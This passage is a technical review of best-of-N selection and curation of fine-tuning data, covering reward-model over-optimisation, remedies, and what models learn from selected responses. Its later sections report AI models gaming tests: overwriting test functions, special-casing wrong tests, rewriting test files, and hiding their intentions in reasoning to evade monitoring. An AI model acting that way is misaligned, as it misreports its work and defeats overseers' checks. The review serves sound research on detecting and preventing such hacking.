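Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain when a decline can happen at all. (This is a different Gui from the lead author of *BoNBoN Alignment*.) They start from $Q(u)$, the average true quality of responses whose score is at quantile $u$. Best-of-N picks a response at quantile $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, so the winners' average quality is

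$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

In the 2% example, $Q(u)$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the bottom 98% of scores and then drops to 0. Putting that curve into the integral gives $0.98^N \times N/(N+1)$ again.

As N grows, selection increasingly favours the highest-scoring responses. At N = 64, 47% of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. A scoring flaw confined to that 1% hardly affects a judge's average accuracy, but it can determine nearly half of the training set.

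An extra candidate changes the winner only if it beats all N earlier ones. For any quantile $u$, the chance that the earlier candidates all fall below it and the new one lands above it is $u^N(1-u)$. Adding a candidate therefore changes average quality by the rises and falls of $Q$, each weighted by this chance:

$$V_{N+1} - V_N = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

The weights are never negative, so $V_N$ can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere. They are largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so as the pool grows, the change in $V_N$ depends more on how $Q$ behaves near the top. The weights peak at the 98th percentile when $N$ is about 49, but a drop there as large as the one in the example outweighs the gains at a much smaller $N$.

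Gui and colleagues also prove that $V_N$ can't have more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ rises to one peak and then falls, so does $V_N$, and a developer can stop at the first N where another candidate no longer helps. If $Q$ has several peaks, $V_N$ may dip and then rise again.

### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Whether $Q$ starts to fall depends on how often the judge makes extreme errors. Suppose half the responses are good (worth 1), half are bad (worth 0), and each score is the response's worth plus a random error. A very high score can then come from a good response with a large error or a bad response with an even larger one. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is good, for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

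| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

If scoring errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of an error falls by a larger factor with each equal increase in its size. A very high score is therefore strong evidence of a good response, and quality keeps improving as N grows. Under a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, the probability falls by the same factor each time. Quality then rises to a plateau, here 73%, and extra candidates don't improve it further.

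Student's t has heavy tails, so far from the centre a slightly larger error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of the response's quality. As N grows, the quality of the selected responses rises at first but eventually falls back to the base model's average. In this set-up the best N is 11. With five degrees of freedom, which makes extreme errors rarer, the best N is between 22 and 24.

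No test on a finite pool can rule out such a decline at a larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that if even a tiny share of otherwise normal errors comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, quality eventually returns to the average as N grows. They cite Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who proved that a penalty on KL divergence need not prevent the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model, and its true quality need not improve.

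Selection can do worse than picking at random if the judge's errors are largest on bad responses. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 on good responses and 2 on bad ones. A score of 5 is four standard deviations above the average for good responses but only two and a half above the average for bad ones. Bad responses outnumber good ones at that score by about 65 to 1, even though every error is normally distributed. With a large enough pool, nearly every selected response is bad. It seems plausible that real judges also make larger errors on bad responses, since answers can be wrong in many ways and a few of them will look excellent.

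Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for where the wrong answers catch up. Suppose the scores of both kinds of answer are normally distributed. Correct answers score higher on average, by $a$ points, but wrong answers have the wider spread, with a standard deviation larger by $b$. The highest wrong score then overtakes the highest correct one at about

$$N^* = e^{a^2/(2b^2)}$$

When $a$ is 1, $N^*$ is about 3,000 if $b$ is 0.25 but about 7 if $b$ is 0.5, so a developer would need to know the spreads very precisely to predict the turning point from this formula.

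Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if the judge usually scores a correct answer above a wrong one. At large N, accuracy depends on whether correct or wrong answers get the highest scores. As N grows, accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but quality still fell once pools had more than 32 candidates.

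### Tests on real reward models

Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. The dataset covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming, and every response has an objective mark. They tested 13 reward models on each of the five tasks, for 65 combinations, and compared the top-scoring eighth of responses with the average response.

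The top eighth was worse than average in only six combinations, all in programming. With the reward model Eurus-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three other reward models made accuracy worse than a random choice from the start. By N = 32, accuracy had fallen by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron was by far the largest of the 13 models, so size alone didn't prevent the failure.

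The wrong programs at the top of the ranking were about 13% longer than other responses and more likely to parse, define the requested function and include documentation. This looks like a confusion of fluency with accuracy, though Gui and colleagues did not test whether these features caused the high scores.

The theory allows for subtler failures than these. Eurus ranked only 54% of pairs of programs correctly and Starling 39%, so an ordinary accuracy test on programming tasks would have revealed both problems. The results also depended on which model wrote the programs: the eighth of responses that Eurus ranked highest was 13 points better than average for Llama 3 8B but 13 points worse for Claude 3 Haiku. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the dataset can't show what happens beyond 32 candidates.

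A separate failure appeared on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when a reward model scored answers without the questions. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each problem. Accuracy did not clearly decline as N grew with any of four reward models given both question and answer. When Tulu-3 8B scored the answers alone, the best N fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy dropped 6.0 points between N = 4 and N = 256.

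The format of the answer-only test, which presented the answer as if the user had written it, may have caused much of the failure. When the placeholder "[Question omitted]" took the question's place, there was again no clear decline, even though Tulu still had no question to compare the answer with. Developers should therefore check that a judge receives responses in the format it was trained on.

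Over-optimisation also occurs in mathematics if the reward model is weak enough. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an OpenAssistant reward model from 2023 with a newer one from Skywork on school mathematics problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from taking a single response to selecting the best of 256.

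| Base model | OpenAssistant judge | Skywork judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

The OpenAssistant judge helped Gemma but made Qwen worse, so a judge that worked for an old base model may harm its replacement. A better judge removed the problem for all three models.

### Capping N with labelled responses

The most direct remedy is to measure true quality at several values of N and use the best one. This requires labels from people or an objective check, on prompts set aside from the rest. Gui and colleagues split their prompts into two halves. If the responses with the top eighth of scores were worse than average on the first half, they capped N at the value that worked best there. Otherwise, they left N at 32. They measured accuracy on the second half.

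The cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points on average across all 65. The quality of the top eighth predicted very well where a cap would help, but pairwise accuracy predicted it almost exactly as well. A developer who already knows the pairwise accuracy for the right task and base model may not need a special test.

Labelling 32 responses to every prompt can be expensive. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one labelled response per prompt, plus unlabelled samples to find its quantile, $u$. They weight each label by $N u^{N-1}$ to estimate quality at any $N$. To reduce noise, they combine the weighted labels with predicted quality for the unlabelled samples. Errors in those predictions don't bias the estimate, because the labels correct them.

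Large pools give most labels almost no weight. At N = 256, nearly 4,000 labelled prompts carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. The estimates are so noisy that an N may have the highest estimate only by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement at each N and choose the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, they use a single response.

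They tested the rule on the hardest case in the table, Qwen with the OpenAssistant judge, where any selection reduces accuracy. Picking the highest estimate led to a harmful N in 73% of trials and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points on average. Using the lower bound reduced these figures to 14% and 0.19 points. This caution makes the gain smaller when the judge is good. For Gemma with the Skywork judge, the gain was 20.6 points with the lower bound and 23.7 with a fixed 256 candidates.

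Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop early without labels. They fit two normal distributions to the scores in a pool, assume that the one with the higher average contains the correct answers, and calculate $N^*$ from the two. That assumption is risky. In the 2% example, the exploits would form the higher-scoring group, and the method would treat them as correct.

### Softer and more cautious selection

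Soft selection picks high-scoring candidates more often without always taking the top one. In one version, the chance of picking a candidate at quantile $u$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$. A $\lambda$ of zero gives a random pick, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) introduced HedgeTune, which sets the strength of selection using both the judge's scores and true quality. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that HedgeTune needs the true quality of every sampled candidate.

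Gui and colleagues tested soft selection with $\lambda$ chosen on labelled prompts. It gained 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, the same as the cap on N, and 0.68 points overall. The two methods did not clearly differ. In the 2% example, soft selection is slightly worse than a cap, with a best average quality of 0.74 against 0.76 for best-of-7, because it still favours the exploits over every other response.

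Pessimistic selection limits how far the developer trusts high scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-N is suboptimal for average true quality when the judge's squared error is small on typical responses. Their alternative penalises selection for making a response much more likely than it was under the base model, and the quality of the responses it selects does not fall as N grows. However, according to Sriraman and Block, ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly either did better than this alternative in Huang and colleagues' experiments or did as well with fewer samples.

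Sriraman and Block propose a different penalty, which applies only to the part of a response's probability that exceeds $M$ times its probability under the base model, where $M$ is a chosen limit. They prove that this keeps the optimal win rate and prevents the decline at large N, and that Huang and colleagues' method can have a much lower win rate. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' result, which uses a different measure of success.

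A similar, simple rule works well in the 2% example. The developer draws a large pool and picks at random from the top fifth by score, which makes no response more than five times as likely as it would be without selection. One in ten of the picks is an exploit, and the other nine have an average quality of 0.91, so the overall average is 0.82, compared with 0.76 for best-of-7. Enlarging the pool never makes the result worse. The right fraction still depends on how common the flaw is, which the developer has to estimate.

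However cautious the selection method is, it can only choose from the responses in the pool. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which also studies pessimistic selection, proves that when true quality is normally distributed, even a perfect choice from N candidates gains at most $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations, or 2.35 for 16 candidates.

Best-of-Tails, by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), estimates how heavy the upper tail of each pool's scores is and moves between best-of-N and more cautious, pessimistic selection accordingly. This needs no labels, but the shape of the scores alone can't show whether the top responses are good, because a long upper tail may consist of excellent answers or of exploits. When Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict failures, the predictions were worse than guessing. They used a simpler measure than Best-of-Tails does and couldn't run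 the method itself on their data, so its performance on these failures is unknown.

### Several judges

An ensemble combines several judges, for example by using the lowest of their scores. In the 2% example, suppose a second judge has its own flaw, which 2% of responses exploit independently of the first. Only 0.04% of responses then exploit both flaws. Ranking by the lower score raises the best N from 7 to about 50 and the average quality at the best N from 0.76 to 0.96. If both judges have the same flaw, adding the second changes nothing.

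Real ensembles fall in between. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) both found that ensembles reduce the problem, though the second also found that they do not eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same shortcuts. For tasks that have an automatic checker, combining it with a reward model probably helps more than adding another reward model.

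### What changes when the winners become training data

Most of this research concerns best-of-N for answering users. A developer who discovers over-optimisation in that setting can lower N immediately, and the base model is unharmed. In curation, fine-tuning trains the model on responses that exploit the judge's errors, and lowering N afterwards does not undo that training.

Repeated rounds of curation also compound. Suppose a model reproduces the winners' distribution exactly after each round, and the judge stays the same. A second round of best-of-4 then picks the best of four responses that each have the distribution of a best-of-4 winner, which amounts to best-of-16. A third round amounts to best-of-64. In the 2% example, average quality would rise from 0.49 to 0.74 after the first round, then fall to 0.68 after the second and 0.27 after the third. Real fine-tuning copies the winners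 less faithfully, but a developer who checks only the N of a single round will still underestimate the total selection.

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the judge between rounds should help. Gao and colleagues calculate from their law for reinforcement learning that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They assume that the constants stay the same in every round, and they did not test the prediction.

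People can also read the winners before training, and selection makes flaws easier to find. In the 2% example, a reviewer who reads 20 random responses from the base model has a 67% chance of seeing no exploit. With 20 winners from pools of 16, the chance is 0.2%. Once the reviewer has found the flaw, the developer can remove the exploits and choose new winners from the same pools, which raises the average quality from 0.68 to 0.94.

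The developer can also use the same pools to test a smaller N. A pool of 64 contains many possible pools of 4 or 16, so the developer can find the winners at each size, have people label a sample of them, and choose N before fine-tuning. But the reviewers must be able to recognise a bad response. The wrong programs that Gui and colleagues found at the top of the ranking were well documented and most of them parsed, so someone reading them quickly might well approve them. Running the programs on tests that the judge never used is a more reliable check.

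## What a model learns from the selected responses

Fine-tuning on the selected responses trains a model to write, in one attempt, responses like those that best-of-N selection picks from a whole pool. The model learns from the mediocre responses that were selected as well as the good ones, and it picks up features that no criterion mentions, such as a habitual opening phrase.

### Copying the winners

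Let $W(y)$ be the share of winners that are response $y$. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y)$ over the winners, which is lowest when $\pi(y) = W(y)$ for every response. So a model that fits the data perfectly gives each response as often as that response wins, rather than always giving the best one. For the bleach question at N = 4, it gives the full explanation (B) 34% of the time and the bare "No." (C) 42% of the time.

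Training reaches these percentages one token at a time. In simplified form, the four responses to the bleach question part ways at three points:

| Choice | Base model | Winners from pools of four |
|---|---|---|
| Start with "No", not "Yes" | 60% | 97% |
| After "No", write a full stop, not a comma | 50% | 78% |
| After "No.", go on to explain, not stop | 33% | 45% |

The percentages in the last column multiply to B's 34%. The largest change is in the first word, because "Yes" almost never wins.

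Every token of a winner counts equally in the loss. B presumably won because it names the chlorine gas, but training raises the probability of "open a window" just as directly. The judge scored the whole response, so a single winner doesn't show which words raised the score. Only comparing many winners with the base model's usual output would show that.

Suppose 30% of the base model's responses open with "Great question!". If the phrase is unrelated to the score, 30% of the selected responses will have it too, and training on them won't change how often the model uses it. Now suppose the phrase opens 40% of the higher-scoring half of responses and 20% of the lower-scoring half. The best of four responses comes from the higher-scoring half about 94% of the time, so 39% of the selected responses will have the phrase. Training on them will make the model use it more often, even though no judge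 rewarded it.

The effect is much larger when the candidates come from a different model, or from the same model under a different prompt. If a teacher model writes "Great question!" in 80% of its responses and the phrase doesn't affect the judge's scores, 80% of the selected responses contain it, and a student trained on them goes from writing it 30% of the time to 80%. Selection changes only the features that correlate with the score, so the student learns all the others at whatever rate the sampling model produced them.

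### Why training on filtered responses raises the expected reward

Imitating good examples is closely related to maximising a reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on filtered responses maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Their three-step argument uses an old inequality from reinforcement learning.

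Let $R(y)$ be 1 if the developer would keep response $y$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model, $\pi$ the model in training, and $J(\pi)$ the chance that the developer would keep a response from $\pi$. The first step rewrites $J$ as an average over the base model's responses, since those are the ones the developer has:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\, R(y)\right]$$

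This works only if the base model can produce every response that the trained model produces. The second step uses the fact that $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$, with $u = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. The third collects the terms:

$$J(\pi) \ge c\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the base model's responses that the developer keeps, and the average is over those responses. Training doesn't change $\pi_0$ or $c$, so it can only change the average of $\log \pi(y)$ over the kept responses, which is what supervised fine-tuning maximises.

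Qin and Springenberg drop the constants, as do Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, who write out the same derivation line by line. Dropping them doesn't affect which model comes out best, but it makes the inequality uninformative, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and $J$ is never negative. Keeping the constants shows how tight the bound is.

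The two sides of $u \ge 1 + \log u$ are equal only at $u = 1$. At $u = 2$ the right side is 1.69, and at $u = 10$ it is only 3.30. The bound is therefore exact before training, when $\pi = \pi_0$ and both sides equal $c$, and it loosens as the model moves away. If the model becomes a perfect copy of the kept responses, its real $J$ is 1, but the bound gives only $c(1 + \log(1/c))$:

| Share of responses kept | Value of the bound | Actual chance of being kept |
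|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 100% |
| 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 100% |

So a loose bound doesn't by itself mean that the training went badly. In this table it means only that the guarantee is weak.

When success is partly luck, discarding failures can leave the fine-tuned policy worse than it could be, because the failures are evidence against unreliable actions. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two actions, one that always succeeds and one that succeeds half the time. The base policy picks each equally often, so it succeeds in 3/4 of attempts. After the developer discards the failures, a third of the remaining examples still show the unreliable action. The fine-tuned policy therefore takes that action a third of the time and succeeds in 5/6 of attempts, whereas always taking the reliable action would succeed every time. In a language model, the unreliable action might be guessing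 between the two remaining options of a multiple-choice question.

Their remedy is to weight each kept example by the current model's probability for it, divided by the base model's. As the reliable action becomes more common, its weight grows, until the policy always takes it. The same feedback could also entrench bad behavior, so they limit the weights. They tested the method on 1,000 curated reasoning examples with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of three problems out of 30. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was smaller, from 60.6% to 64.1%.

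Zhu and colleagues found that a related kind of reweighting can do harm. It weights each example by the model's own probability for it, which gives a tighter bound but lets the model drift. They trained on 10,000 examples per subject and compared average accuracy:

| Training | Medicine (Llama 2 7B) | Mathematics (Qwen2.5 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 16.7% |
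| Reweighted | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Reweighted, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | 42.0% | 28.8% |

Reweighting favours examples to which the model already assigns high probability. That seems to help when the base model is strong in the subject, as Qwen is in mathematics, and to hurt when the model has to learn new facts.

### The same result for best-of-N

Best-of-N has no fixed $R$, since a response may win in one pool and lose in another. But a response at quantile $u$ beats the other N − 1 candidates with probability $u^{N-1}$, and the derivation still holds with that probability in place of $R$. Fine-tuning on winners therefore maximises a lower bound on the probability that the trained model's response beats N − 1 new responses from the base model. At N = 4, this probability is 25% for the base model itself. For a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of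 winners, the bound is 41% and the actual probability is 4/7, or 57%.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about image generators, restates and extends the known link between selection and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Under its formula, the distribution of best-of-N winners is exactly the one that maximises the average of $(N-1)\log u$ minus the KL divergence from the base model, where $u$ is the fraction of the base model's responses to the same prompt that score lower than the given response.

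At N = 4, moving a response from the 10th percentile to the 50th adds 4.8 to that reward, while moving it from the 90th to the 99th adds 0.29. Training on responses selected from small pools therefore mostly teaches the model to avoid poor responses, and does little to teach it to turn good responses into excellent ones.

### Repeated rounds

If the model copies the winners perfectly in every round, $k$ rounds of best-of-$N$ are equivalent to one round of best-of-$N^k$. After the first round, the model's response falls below the base model's quantile $u$ with probability $u^N$. In the next round, all $N$ candidates fall below $u$ with probability $(u^N)^N = u^{N^2}$. After $k$ rounds the probability is $u^{N^k}$, the same as for the best of $N^k$ candidates from the base model. Three rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-64, as in the example of the flawed judge.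 They need 12 candidates per prompt instead of 64, plus two extra training runs.

The result requires the same judge in every round, candidates from the latest model, and perfect copying. Perfect copying is the least realistic of these conditions. If the base model gives an excellent answer 0.1% of the time, in theory that probability rises to 0.4% after one round, 1.6% after two and 6.2% after three. But the dataset has one winner per prompt, and in the first round about 249 prompts in 250 will have some other winner. The model can learn to write such answers only by generalising from the few prompts where one was selected.

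Meta's *Llama 2* paper shows that training on selected responses can make a model worse at some tasks. Meta sampled responses from its 70-billion-parameter chat model, with up to 100 per prompt in experiments, and trained the smaller chat models on the best ones. Through the third version, each round used only the best responses from the version just before it. Most abilities improved, but the third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data and reported that this brought large improvements.

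The theory does not predict that a model would lose the ability to rhyme. Plausibly, few prompts called for rhymes, and rhyming added little to the reward model's scores. If so, small errors in copying the selected responses would carry over into the next round's candidates, and selection would not correct them. Keeping selected responses from earlier rounds in the dataset limits this, because some of them come from a model that could still rhyme.

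For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta ran six rounds and typically sampled between 10 and 30 candidates per prompt. Six perfect rounds at N = 10 would be equivalent to choosing the best of a million candidates. The real figure must be far lower, since Meta collected new human comparisons for each round and followed the fine-tuning with training on preference pairs. In later rounds, Meta also used system prompts, which are instructions that users don't normally see, to steer the candidates towards a particular tone or format. This deliberately uses imitation to teach the model features that the judge need not score.

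DeepSeek-R1 (2025) put the selection step between two stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from a model that had already learned to reason, and kept the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages, ran on in long paragraphs or contained blocks of code, because people found it hard to read. The selection worked more like two pass/fail filters than a ranking. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions and other tasks.

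DeepSeek then fine-tuned its original base model, rather than the model that had produced the reasoning, on the whole set. It also trained smaller models on the same data without further reinforcement learning. In Qin and Springenberg's comparison, the 32-billion-parameter model from this group scores 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for an ordinary chat model from the same Qwen family. Projects from 2026, such as *Marathoner* and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, still sample from a strong model, filter the responses, and fine-tune a different model.

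### What the discarded responses could teach

Training on a fixed dataset to lower the probability of bad responses while raising that of good ones can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The training objective adds the log-probabilities of good responses and subtracts those of bad ones, and a log-probability can fall without limit. Cutting a bad response's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the objective as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of responses that the model has almost stopped writing, which eventually damages everything else it writes.

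Fine-tuning on good responses alone avoids this, because no probability can rise above 1. But Le Roux and colleagues point out that it wastes the compute used to generate the bad ones, especially on hard problems, where good responses are rare. Fine-tuning this way also keeps the model closer to the one that generated the data, so the developer has to draw new samples sooner to make further progress.

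Their own method trains on good responses as fine-tuning does. It also trains the model away from bad responses, giving each a weight that shrinks as the model unlearns it. The weight is the model's current probability for the response divided by its probability under the sampling model, up to a maximum of 1. If the probability of the dangerous answer to the bleach question falls from 40% to 4%, its weight drops to a tenth of its original value. In a test on school mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model kept improving with this method. Training against bad responses at full weight made the model much worse, and with PPO it stopped improving.

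Training on preference pairs, which also uses bad responses, did better than either but still fell well short of the new method. One weakness is that the usual objective, DPO, rewards a growing gap between the chosen and the rejected response, so it can improve while both become less likely. For example, if the probability of the chosen response falls from 10% to 8% and that of the rejected one falls from 10% to 1%, the objective still improves.

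The difference between ignoring bad behaviour and discouraging it also appears in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. With no countermeasure, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of its responses. When the researchers used a perfect detector to flag these responses, leaving them out of the updates reduced the rate to 0.9%, and penalising them instead reduced it to about zero.

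When the researchers only screened out flagged responses, the model's attempts to replace the test function kept increasing. Screening removed responses that passed solely because of the loophole, but the habit could remain in responses that also solved the problem. With less reliable detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Penalties harmed the model's programming ability slightly more than screening did, presumably because they sometimes penalized legitimate code. Best-of-N curation is a form of screening, so it probably also misses bad habits that accompany good answers.

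### Honest solutions that taught cheating

In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions to programming problems, and the resulting model cheated more. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass them all only by adding a special case that returned the test's incorrect output for that input. The researchers counted this as a hack.

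They generated the training data in three steps:

1. They gave the model a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, or it would not get a reward. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
2. They drew ten solutions per problem and selected for honest ones, with a language model as the judge.
3. They removed any remaining hacks, partly by hand. Manual checks caught two or three that the judge had missed.

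This left 146 examples, each with some written reasoning followed by an honest program. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, either with or without the system prompt. Training with the prompt made the model hack less, as one would expect, but training without it made the model hack more than before on new problems of the same kind.

The researchers attribute the model's special-casing to the reasoning in the selected responses. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests before deciding to start with the correct logic. The judge checked only the final program for special-casing, but the loss covers every token, so training also taught the model to think about special-casing unprompted. The model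 then thinks about special-casing more often and sometimes does it.

Another possible explanation is that the text carried a hidden trace that affects only GPT-4o-mini. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. For every model, though, leaving out the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so a trace specific to GPT-4o-mini can't fully explain the results. The honest endings push hacking down and the reasoning pushes it up, and the first effect is likely to be larger in a model that already hacks a lot, which would explain why hacking rose in some models and fell in others.

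These results call for caution because the dataset is tiny and the researchers tested only one kind of task. The mismatch between the sampling prompt and the training prompt also explains much of the effect. Developers have long used this mismatch deliberately to make a model behave as if it had a helpful prompt when it doesn't, and it probably works for bad prompts too. One headline comparison is even less reliable. Training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt, but in the second case the model could have learned to hack only when told to.

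The most useful missing control is training on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the cause. The researchers agreed that this control would be valuable. They don't think the effect explains why leading models hack today.

The safest approach to curation is to sample and train under the same prompt, since hacking fell when the researchers did that. Judging the reasoning as well as the answer might also help, but the model may learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model did this, and kept hacking, when it was under strong pressure to keep its reasoning clean. That was in reinforcement learning, which applies much more pressure than selecting among ten candidates.

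### Traits hidden in filtered data

A careful reader could see the problem in the text from the programming experiment, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where no reader could, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. No criterion for accuracy, fluency or safety could have filtered out this preference, because each list looks ordinary.

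The effect depends on the teacher and student models being closely related. A list of numbers from a teacher model that prefers cats differs very slightly from what the student would have written. The easiest way for a closely related student to match those differences may be to acquire the preference that caused them.

Subliminal learning is also more fragile than it first appeared. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose capacity depends on its rank. Before training, a Qwen student named wolves in 9% of its answers. After training with a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32, and 22% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the effect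 disappeared.

Transfer also required using the same system prompt in training and testing. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with Qwen's default prompt and tested it with none, wolves never rose above about 13%. Some animals didn't transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

Calling the effect an artifact may understate the risk, because LoRA is very common and many developers use one fixed system prompt throughout. In one such configuration, the student named wolves 98% of the time. The work also doesn't establish what happened in Cloud and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

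In best-of-N curation, the risk of transferring an unwanted trait is small when a model trains on its own selected responses, sampled under its normal prompt, because there are no traits from another model to pick up. The risk is larger when the candidates come from a sibling model with a known problem, because filtering that model's outputs for good behaviour may not keep the problem out of the student.

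### When one winner in eighty is a cheat

Most selection is less careful than in these experiments, and some cheating responses get through. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. In their task, a model must combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another that contains the test, and it can edit both. The model can solve the task by writing a correct expression, or cheat by changing the target to something easier or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

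Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Many developers filter such data this way. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the attempts they kept, fewer than 200, were hacks. The researchers fine-tuned several models on this dataset and then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the same test as the reward.

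Only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning step. When fine-tuned first, several of the others began to hack within 100 training steps. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually hacked on 96% of problems. Its rate had been close to zero before reinforcement learning, so a developer who tested the fine-tuned model then would have found almost no hacking.

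The few bad examples also determined how Qwen2.5-7B cheated. It rewrote the test almost every time, while a smaller model that had discovered hacking on its own changed the target. Qwen2.5-7B also cheated on other programming problems, in a different way. On a standard benchmark, the share of its passing solutions that used tricks such as copying expected outputs into the code rose from 3% to 38%.

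Models varied widely in how readily they learned to hack. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to. Llama 3.2 3B hacked on fewer than 20% of problems after training on the original data, but on about 80% in a separate test where hacks made up at least 5% of a smaller dataset. The 1.2% figure is therefore not a general threshold. All of these models have eight billion parameters or fewer.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero during reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. Removing every hack wasn't enough in the GPT-4o-mini experiment, probably because the prompt was different. Nothing had pushed o4-mini towards cheating, so its honest solutions probably contained little reasoning about how to cheat.

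Larger pools can make this kind of contamination worse. Suppose a model solves a very hard problem 1% of the time and hacks the test 2% of the time. A single attempt passes 3% of the time, so at N = 1 the problem rarely enters the dataset. At N = 64 it enters 86% of the time, and two thirds of the passing responses are hacks. The developer can't distinguish hacks from real solutions with a pass-or-fail test, so the hardest problems end up with the least trustworthy answers.

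Another approach is to leave the bad examples in and counteract them during reinforcement learning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with hacks in 10% of its demonstrations, and added a reward from a classifier trained to distinguish the model's responses from the demonstrations. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell to almost zero. The proposed explanation is that once hacks were more common in the model's responses than in the demonstrations, the classifier treated a hack as evidence that the model had written the response, and the reward fell. If so, the protection depends on most of the demonstrations being free of hacks.

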